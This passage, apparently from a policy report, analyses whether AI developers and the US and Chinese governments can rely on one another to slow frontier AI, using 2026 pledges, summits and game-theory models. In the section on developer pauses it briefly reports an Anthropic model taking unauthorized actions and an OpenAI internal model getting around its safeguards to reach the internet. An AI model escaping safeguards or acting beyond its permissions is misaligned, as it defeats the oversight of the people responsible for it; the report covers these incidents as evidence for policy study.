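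The clauses in the 2025 frameworks work in the opposite direction, since they let a developer lower its safeguards because a rival has. Under limits it set itself, OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Even so, one careless company could give several others an excuse to lower their safeguards. If B has four rivals, including A, and each has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, there is about a 34 percent chance that at least one of them will. A can keep its own safeguards in place, but it cannot control what the other three do. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip over time.

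Anthropic's older policy came closest to a promise that did not depend on anyone else, although a 2024 version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

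The replacement limits any delay to the length of Anthropic's lead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario, quotes the new policy and applies it to a case where Anthropic has a two-month lead and no strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until it has such an argument or has used up the two months. A company that doubts its rivals would do roughly the same under the break-even formula. But the policy requires less delay as the lead shrinks, and none if Anthropic falls behind, while Armstrong's model predicts the most corner-cutting when the race is closest.

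In November 2026, Amodei made a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not make this conditional on a lead, but he gave outsiders no test for when the company should have reached that conclusion, so B could not hold Anthropic to the promise.

### The statements of 2026

Industry leaders talked about slowing down much more in 2026 than before, but none of their main statements was a binding commitment. The table places these statements on the ladder from the first chapter.

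| Date | Statement | Position on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis and Amodei at Davos | Expressed sympathy, close to a conditional statement |
| June | Anthropic's call for a pause option | Proposal for a conditional pause |
| July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Expressed sympathy, from employees |
| 12 September | Endorsements by four company leaders | Sympathy on pace, with voluntary pledges from two companies on evaluators |
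| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary pledge on audits, nothing on pace |
| 30 November | Essays from Anthropic and OpenAI | An act and a pledge from Anthropic, proposals from OpenAI |
| 3 December | Dates for the accord | Voluntary pledge with deadlines |

At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, so a single holdout anywhere would have released them both. Neither said how long the pause would last or how anyone would verify it. Around the same time, according to Semafor, both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

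In June, four months after Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone, its co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Favaro called for a protocol for deciding on a collective pause, and compared it to the international regulation of nuclear weapons. Developers would need a way to make sure that nobody kept working in secret, probably through checks by other labs, according to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The protocol and the means of checking did not yet exist. An analysis from Fudan University points out that the condition was demanding, since well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same terms. Both the United States and China would therefore have to take part.

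In July, 1,171 employees of leading developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build those means. The statement bound no company, and signers who added comments did so in a personal capacity. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatures are still some evidence of who inside each company might support a delay. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and the chief scientist of Meta AI. A can better judge whether the people who run B's training would resist a pause from such signatures than from a spokesman's remark.

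At ten in the morning on 12 September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the technology, Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Berkowitz recounts that Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and that Altman and Hassabis had endorsed the essay by the evening. Musk's support surprised many people who follow the industry. Hassabis was more guarded, writing that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

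None of the four said how much slower his company would go, or from what date. The day's only firm promises were about access. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. (An antitrust suit over the September statements followed.)

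The White House accord of 29 September was more formal but asked for less. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company promised controls on its models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the accord created no legal duty or penalty, did not define an independent auditor and did not require companies to publish the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the leaders of Microsoft and several other firms attended the meeting but did not sign.

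The four layers were a real addition for some of the signers. In 2025 the frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia did not provide for internal audit, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver gave their boards a strong role. But a company could meet every term of the accord while training as fast as its chips allowed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump said at the signing event that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", which offered little encouragement to any developer hoping the government would press its rivals to slow down.

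On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay its next training run and adopt a waiting period before using new models for research. The same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that society limit how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards before each successive threshold. They also wanted common standards so that companies that take longer over testing do not lose out to faster ones, according to Business Standard.

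The accord has had deadlines since 3 December. By the end of that month, each signer is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. Each also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to the White House, quoted in CNA (2026), the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting by then. The deadlines make it much easier to catch a company that does nothing. They help less in judging whether the audits are any good, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

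### What the developers did

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI said the pause set it back competitively.

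A can conclude from these pauses that each company's managers are able to stop a major training run and will accept some loss to do it, which was one of A's questions about ability. The pauses are much weaker evidence about whether either company would slow down for a partner's sake, because each had just discovered a fault in its own systems and had reason to stop even if its rivals raced ahead. Neither pause was therefore reliance in the sense used here. A could expect B to pause after a similar incident, but could not infer that B would delay a run that seemed to be going well.

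Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence. The company moved the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by then. Six weeks could be a large part of any lead it has over its American rivals.

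The delay may still have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic keeps that benefit whatever its rivals do. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Other news may explain the rise, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

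The waiting period is a smaller step. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. If a company trained such a model every ten weeks, a 14-day wait would remove a fifth of the time in which each model could speed up research before its successor arrived. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would remove nearly all of it. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time. For now, its wait is about a fifth as long as the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. One would expect this both from a developer that wants to slow down but fears doing so alone and from one that wants credit without giving up much.

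The promise about evaluators has produced results too. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and in November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The report could give a rival some idea of how quickly Anthropic was moving, and Fudenberg and Koh think this kind of openness makes pacing easier to sustain. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full "employee-like access" they were promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. A rival still has to guess about the most important training runs if evaluators cannot see them.

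Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. One of Google's managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced that it had paused general releases of new frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November too.

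Releases like these do not prove critics' claim that the September endorsements meant nothing. A company may have done most of the work on an autumn model before 12 September, and Altman had said that pacing did not mean stopping. Releases are also a poor measure of how fast a developer is improving its models in private. The training runs that each company starts after September are a better test, and by early December only Anthropic's delay had clearly changed one. Google's record is the hardest to reconcile with its leaders' statements, because Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's direction but Google was publicly going faster.

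### Sincere, self-serving or seeking publicity

Suppose B is one of these companies. A has to decide what B's friendly statements mean, and observers have explained such statements in quite different ways.

On the most generous reading, the developers want to slow down but competition prevents them. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* describe their companies this way, and this reading explains why Anthropic dropped its pledge in February and called for a collective pause in June. It also fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company paces if it expects the others to. A company in that position would keep asking for common rules but take only small steps alone, which describes Anthropic's conduct fairly well.

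David Sacks suspects that the companies want regulation to protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. On the night of 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they did not, their statements would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that the antitrust exemption Amodei wanted would let a few powerful companies from one country set the limits for everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules written for firms with many lawyers would let those firms write the rules and keep others out.

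Berkowitz mentions a different kind of self-interest. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal, and mild restraint may have been the industry's best chance of avoiding something worse. The companies also had investors to impress. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and in its draft prospectus it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Such warnings may be honest, but they also promote the product by implying that it is powerful.

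A company could have several of these motives at once, and A does not need B's motives to be pure. As with the shopkeeper in the first chapter, A can count on B's self-interest for as long as it lasts. But what B would do next depends on which motives it has.

| If B is mainly | What B would probably do if A delayed | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere but trapped | Follow, if it could confirm A's delay | B delays a run soon after a rival does, and lets evaluators see it |
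| Seeking protective rules | Slow down visibly until the law passes | B favours rules that burden small firms more and resists those that bind itself |
| Avoiding a harsher law | Slow down while the threat lasts | B loses interest once Congress does |
| Seeking publicity | Praise A and keep training | B's announcements are prominent, but its training schedule doesn't change |

Some of this evidence is already available, mostly about Anthropic. Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying a run without waiting for a law. It announced the delay four weeks after the midterm elections and after it had sold its shares, so neither the campaign nor the share sale can easily explain it. A company seeking only protection would also not choose Amodei's legislative proposals. He opposes broad limits on stricter state laws and wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply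 with federal rules. But an established company can afford such rules more easily than a new one, so his proposals do not rule out regulatory capture.

How much an act by B should change A's confidence that B is sincere depends on how likely an insincere company would be to do the same. Suppose A initially thinks B is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 95 percent of sincere companies and 90 percent of insincere ones would sign the White House accord, B's signature raises A's estimate that B is sincere only to 51 percent. If 40 percent of sincere companies but only 10 percent of insincere ones would delay a run by six weeks, a delay raises it to 80 percent. But if A thinks 30 percent of insincere companies would also delay, perhaps because they needed the time for security work anyway, the estimate rises only to 57 percent. So people who agree about what Anthropic did can disagree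 about how strongly it suggests that the company is sincere.

There is less evidence about the other companies. OpenAI paused after an incident and promised access to evaluators, but by early December it had not announced a delay like Anthropic's. Google, Meta and SpaceX have mostly offered endorsements and signatures, which even an insincere company could provide. Better evidence should come in January, when Anthropic will have to start its training run or extend the delay, and its rivals will have had two months to decide whether to match the delay. The accord's auditors should also have started work by then, but they will check the companies' controls, not their speed.

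## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

American developers might persuade one another to slow down, but a wider slowdown would need Chinese developers to join, and only the two governments could arrange that. The two countries' leaders reached some understanding about AI at four meetings between November 2024 and November 2026. They signed no AI treaty at these meetings, so most of what outsiders know comes from officials' remarks and from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting. Each government chooses what to leave out of its account, so a point that both include is better established than one that only one mentions.

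| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders talked about possibly cooperating on guardrails | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The same |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Minimum guardrails, and a human involved in any major military operation | More communication about safety risks, and AI always under human control |

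### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could honour it while using AI to detect incoming missiles and advise on whether to fire back, as long as a person gave the order. The two leaders announced no way to verify compliance, and their officials' talks on nuclear arms had already stalled. But the promise is easy to keep, because neither leader has an obvious reason to let a machine make that decision.

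### A dialogue and an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They exchanged views on risks and governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Two years later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were still asking whether the two countries could resume official talks.

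An American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, helped to revive the two countries' talks on AI. It was unusually good at finding software flaws, and in April 2026 Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such models from China while Chinese networks remained exposed to them. Lee thinks this gives Beijing an incentive to support rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis. For a planner in Washington, that incentive is better evidence of future cooperation than friendly language is.

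After the Beijing summit in May, President Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which ones, he answered "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*. Days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

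Both governments also said they wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compares their readouts and finds that the two governments meant different things by the phrase. The White House presented a package of trade deals, while China's foreign minister said stability included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests", Taiwan among them. Liu lists AI among the hardest questions, which the new US-China trade board seems designed to leave out. American planners would be wrong to read the shared phrase as a promise of restraint in AI.

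The new dialogue began in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, the leaders agreed to hold another round and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The American and Chinese accounts of this agreement nearly match. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the same purpose and month.

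The two accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it AI. The name matters little, but the discrepancy shows that one government's report of an agreement may not describe what the other will do.

The channel was still mostly a plan. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

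### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November differently. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent counted this agreement among the trip's major achievements.

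VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) summarises the Chinese readout, in which Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

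These accounts are compatible. Xi may have agreed to Bessent's wording in conversation but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more specific. Few people know exactly what the leaders said, just as few knew what was in the note that Roosevelt and Churchill initialled at Hyde Park.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out a fuller agenda for the next round of the dialogue, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides had confirmed the round for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether the round took place, so a planner should count on only one completed round since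 the talks resumed.

### What both governments were doing meanwhile

Trump ruled out a slowdown on the day the two governments published the results of the September summit. He told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and said China wanted to stop American progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his estimate that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he said. Trump wants to keep the whole lead, whereas Amodei thinks the United States can use part of that time for safety.

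He sounded a little more open after Shenzhen. "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", he said, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He did not mention the speed of development.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand its use of AI and drones. The command is consistent with the understanding that Bessent described, since a person could still approve each major operation. Both militaries could therefore automate a great deal without breaking that understanding.

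China has not offered to slow down either. Xi has asked for AI to remain under human control, but not for it to develop more slowly. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee expects Beijing to write rules for agents while speeding up their deployment. Beijing also held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had agreed to allow them. Trump said this was because China wanted to develop its own chips.

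The United States and China disagree about who should write the rules for AI as well as what the rules should be. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). In September 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally. The spokesman said that China would keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

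### How the record looks from each capital

Chinese planners could find good reasons to doubt American calls for a pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examines Anthropic's June proposal, and some of its objections would be familiar to officials in Washington. A pause would be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which inspectors can count, because a developer can train a model covertly in a private data centre. Several generations of models might also appear while diplomats negotiated.

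Others concern Anthropic's ties to the American state. The Fudan researchers cite reports that the company sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They add that Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance mainly protects Americans. A week after the pause proposal, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners' access to its newest models, close to the situation Lee says China feared. When Amodei called for pacing in September, he also asked for tighter limits on chips for China. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Americans want to slow down together only after making sure China stays behind.

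The Fudan researchers doubt that any major state would choose to restrict its own capabilities. If Chinese officials share this doubt, they will expect the United States to break a slowdown and will have little reason to begin one themselves.

Other Chinese analysts see more promise in the official talks. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told CBS News that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggest an effort to make stability more durable. Wu Xinbo of Fudan thought Trump's warmth in Shenzhen showed that his party's midterm losses had not changed his approach to China. He wanted officials on both sides to put the leaders' understandings into practice. He Weiwen, also of the Center for China and Globalization, thought the United States should go first by addressing the problems its chip rules had created.

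A planner in Washington could read the same events as evidence that China talks about safety to slow down the country in the lead, which is roughly Trump's view. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times believed almost the opposite, that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each side thinks the other is negotiating from weakness, each may take a concession as a sign that it should hold out for more, which makes it harder to be the first to concede.

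Some specialists in the United States are more hopeful. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argued in the DigiChina forum that the concerns Mythos raised in both capitals call for crisis channels and defensive cooperation as well as export controls. He suggested that Washington at least consider helping China protect its critical infrastructure. China could benefit from this help while still racing to develop AI, so the offer would not depend on China slowing down.

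### What other countries could add

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the signers. The signers agreed to set up working groups but did not promise to develop AI more slowly. The State Department proposed a working group on AI security and resilience. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings", although the declaration does not name China.

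These countries could still make a slowdown easier to check. Several make chips or host large data centres, so they could report how much computing power foreign customers rent. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. But China may not trust evidence from countries that it thinks have sided with the United States, and it would not change its plans because of evidence it doesn't trust.

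The Netherlands may be better placed to deal with both sides. It is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and its foreign minister opposed an American bill that would further restrict exports of this equipment to China. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international rules for military AI. The statement went further than anything China published about military AI after Shenzhen, but it committed neither country to a particular limit. The Netherlands also develops no frontier models, so it could not offer to slow their development.

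### What a planner can count on

The record is enough to justify planning on contact with China after an AI incident, mainly because the United States would lose little if China did not respond. Both governments have announced a channel for such contact, and both would want to know whether a cyberattack came from a runaway model or from the other's military. Suppose the United States spends 1 unit on staff, translators and a list of incidents worth reporting, and a working channel would be worth 20 in a crisis. It would gain 19 if China used the channel and lose 1 if not, so it should prepare if it thinks the chance that China will use it is more than 5 percent.

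However, neither government should assume that the other will answer its calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Each government therefore needs its own way to detect incidents. A useful warning about a model could also reveal a weakness, so the first alerts may contain very little information.

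Planning on human control of nuclear decisions is also reasonable and involves almost no reliance on the other country, because each country is safer if its own leaders make those decisions, whatever the other does. Relying on the statement for more would be riskier. For example, if the United States reduced its ability to respond to a surprise attack because China had promised human control, it would be relying on a commitment it cannot check.

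The understanding about major military operations is weaker, because only one side has described it and nobody has defined "major". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machines' recommendations. A military could therefore keep a person formally in charge who rarely questions those recommendations. Neither country should weaken its defences against autonomous attack in reliance on this understanding.

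By contrast, the two countries have made no promise about a shared slowdown. Trump has repeatedly refused to slow down, China has set targets for faster adoption, and neither government has published even a conditional statement about pace. A planner who needed to be 67 percent sure that the other country would follow could not justify an estimate close to that from this record. The United States could therefore plan only on a slowdown no longer than its own lead.

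Even the narrow understandings depend on a fragile relationship. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has only two years left in office. The two countries also conduct their AI dialogue through the trade talks, and the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026) reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using its chip rules to suppress Chinese AI. A planner who wants the incident channel to survive a trade dispute should try to get its staff and procedures agreed in writing before the truce ends.

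## Whether acting first brings the partner along

A's own decision may change the chance that B cooperates, a possibility the calculations so far have left out. If A delays its training run, B may conclude that A is serious and delay too, or it may speed up to take the lead.

### The break-even point for a partner who reacts

Let *p* be the chance that B cooperates if A acts first, and *q* the chance that B cooperates if A carries on as before. The payoffs are the same as earlier: *a* = 10 if both hold back, *b* = −6 if only A does, *c* = 6 if only B does and *d* = 2 if neither does. A can expect *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* from acting first and *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d* from waiting, so acting first is better when:

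*p* > ((*d* − *b*) + *q*(*c* − *d*)) / (*a* − *b*)

With these numbers, *p* has to be above 0.5 + *q*/4. If A's decision makes no difference to B, *p* equals *q* and the formula gives the earlier threshold of 0.67.

| Chance B cooperates if A waits (*q*) | Chance B cooperates if A acts first (*p*) | A expects from waiting | A expects from acting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
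| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

If acting first raises the chance that B cooperates from 0.2 to 0.6, A should do it, even though 0.6 is below 0.67. Waiting would spare A the risk of holding back alone, but B would then probably race. If acting first lowers the chance from 0.7 to 0.6, A should wait. In both cases B is 60 percent likely to cooperate after A acts, so A also needs to estimate how likely B is to cooperate if A waits.

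Even if B would never cooperate without A's example, acting first is worthwhile for A only if B is more likely than not to follow, because A still loses heavily if B doesn't.

The new formula also changes the advice for a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that *Against racing to AGI* attributes to supporters of racing (3, 0, 4 and 2), the earlier formula gave an impossible threshold of 200 percent. Under the new one, A should act first if *p* is above (2 + 2*q*)/3, which is 67 percent if B would otherwise certainly race. So someone who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma can still have reason to go first, as long as B's choice depends on A's. In a single round, a B with the same payoffs would race anyway. B would follow A's lead only if it expected to meet A again, or if A's move changed B's view of its own interests.

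A also has reason to distrust its estimate of *p*. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) describes a "curse of the initial mover" among countries deciding whether to cut pollution. The country that goes first is the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it has probably overestimated that response. Winning bidders in auctions have the same problem. Suppose three developers put *p* at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and all put *q* at 0.2. Only the most optimistic will act, since its estimate of *p* is the only one above the threshold of 0.55. If the true figure is 0.5, that developer will get 2 on average by acting, compared with 2.8 by waiting.

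### Why a good example can backfire

Much of the theory about acting before an agreement comes from environmental economics. In the model in *Global environmental problems* (Hoel 1991), every country benefits from every cut in emissions but pays only for its own. Each extra cut is worth less than the one before, so if one country cuts more than its narrow interest requires, the others gain less from further cuts of their own and cut less.

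Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, built a version with five countries. When each acts in its own interest, one country cuts 30 units and the other four cut 47 each, for a total of 218. If that one country comes to care more about the environment, it cuts 40 and the others cut 46 each. The total rises to 224, so its ten extra units reduce emissions by only six.

Hoel found a worse outcome if the countries then negotiate. A country that has already made cuts bargains from a weaker position, and total cuts after the talks can be smaller than if it had waited. He concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to press their own government to go first.

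Hoel deliberately left out the possibility that others would copy the first country, so his analysis covers only cases where its example has no influence. His offsetting effect also depends on one country's cuts making another's less valuable. This could happen in AI if A's caution made the world safe enough for B to take more risks. But if one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, A's delay achieves little until B delays too, and B has more reason to delay once A has. Hoel's offsetting effect would not arise in this situation, which is known as a stag hunt.

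Partners may also use the time before talks to strengthen their bargaining position. In the 1992 working paper *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, which he later published with Wolfgang Buchholz, Konrad showed that a country may choose a technology that makes cutting emissions expensive, even when one that makes it cheaper is available at no extra cost. This convinces other countries that it will not cut much, so they cut more. If the countries negotiate later, it also has less to fear from the talks failing.

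*Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) finds three such effects in a model where two regions set policy now and negotiate later. Each region ends up with what it would have had if the talks failed, plus a share of the gain from agreeing. A region that has locked in high pollution makes failure more painful for the other, which then concedes more. The high-polluting region also has less reason to invest in clean equipment, because it would pollute more if the talks failed and so find the equipment less useful. And if each unit of pollution does more damage than the last, a region that is bound to pollute heavily forces the other to cut. In the model, postponing the talks always leads to more pollution afterwards than an immediate agreement would, and sometimes to more than if the regions never negotiated.

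Suppose A and B expect to negotiate a joint slowdown next year. The agreement would be worth 20 in total, and each would get 4 if the talks failed, so an equal split of the gain gives each of them 10. Now suppose B starts a crash programme before the talks. This reduces the agreement's total value to 19, but if the talks failed, A would get only 1 while B would still get 4. An equal split of the gain now gives B 11 and A 8. If A delays a training run before the talks, the programme becomes more effective because B catches up sooner.

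A could try to prevent this by asking for a smaller agreement first. Beccherle and Tirole suggest that countries unable to agree on an ambitious climate treaty should at least limit the permits for future pollution that they hand out before a treaty is reached. A and B might similarly agree on how much computing power each may add before the talks.

Setting an example fails most simply when others benefit from it and do nothing. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 24 groups of five economics students, who played countries deciding on emissions over ten rounds. In half of the groups, one country chose first and the others saw its choice. Leaders in 10 of these 12 groups began at or near the level of emissions that was best for everyone. A selfish leader would have cut less than if everyone had chosen at once, and left the others to make up some of the difference.

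Three of those groups cooperated fully until at least the second-to-last round. In the other seven, most followers took advantage of the leader and anyone who had joined in. Average cuts were 12 to 20 percent larger with a leader, but there were too few groups to rule out chance. Leaders earned no more than they would have without going first.

### When others follow

In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998), the economist Benjamin Hermalin asked why anyone should follow a leader who gains by misleading them. In his model, a manager knows more than her team about what their effort will achieve. She shares in the team's results, so she wants everyone else to work hard whether or not the project is promising, and they learn little from her enthusiasm. If she puts in long hours before they decide how hard to work, they have reason to believe her, because she would be wasting her own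 time on a bad project.

Brandt applies this idea to pollution. Suppose one country learns that cutting emissions is cheap, and other countries have similar costs. The others can't check its figures, but it can show that they are true by making a large cut. The others then cut more too, because they have learned about their own costs. They learn less when the countries' costs are less similar.

An AI developer that acts first could give its partner two kinds of information. If developer A delays a training run and keeps its customers, developer B learns that it could probably delay without losing its own. If A stops because of something its tests have found, B learns that its own models may be dangerous. OpenAI's rivals could have learned this from its pause in September 2026.

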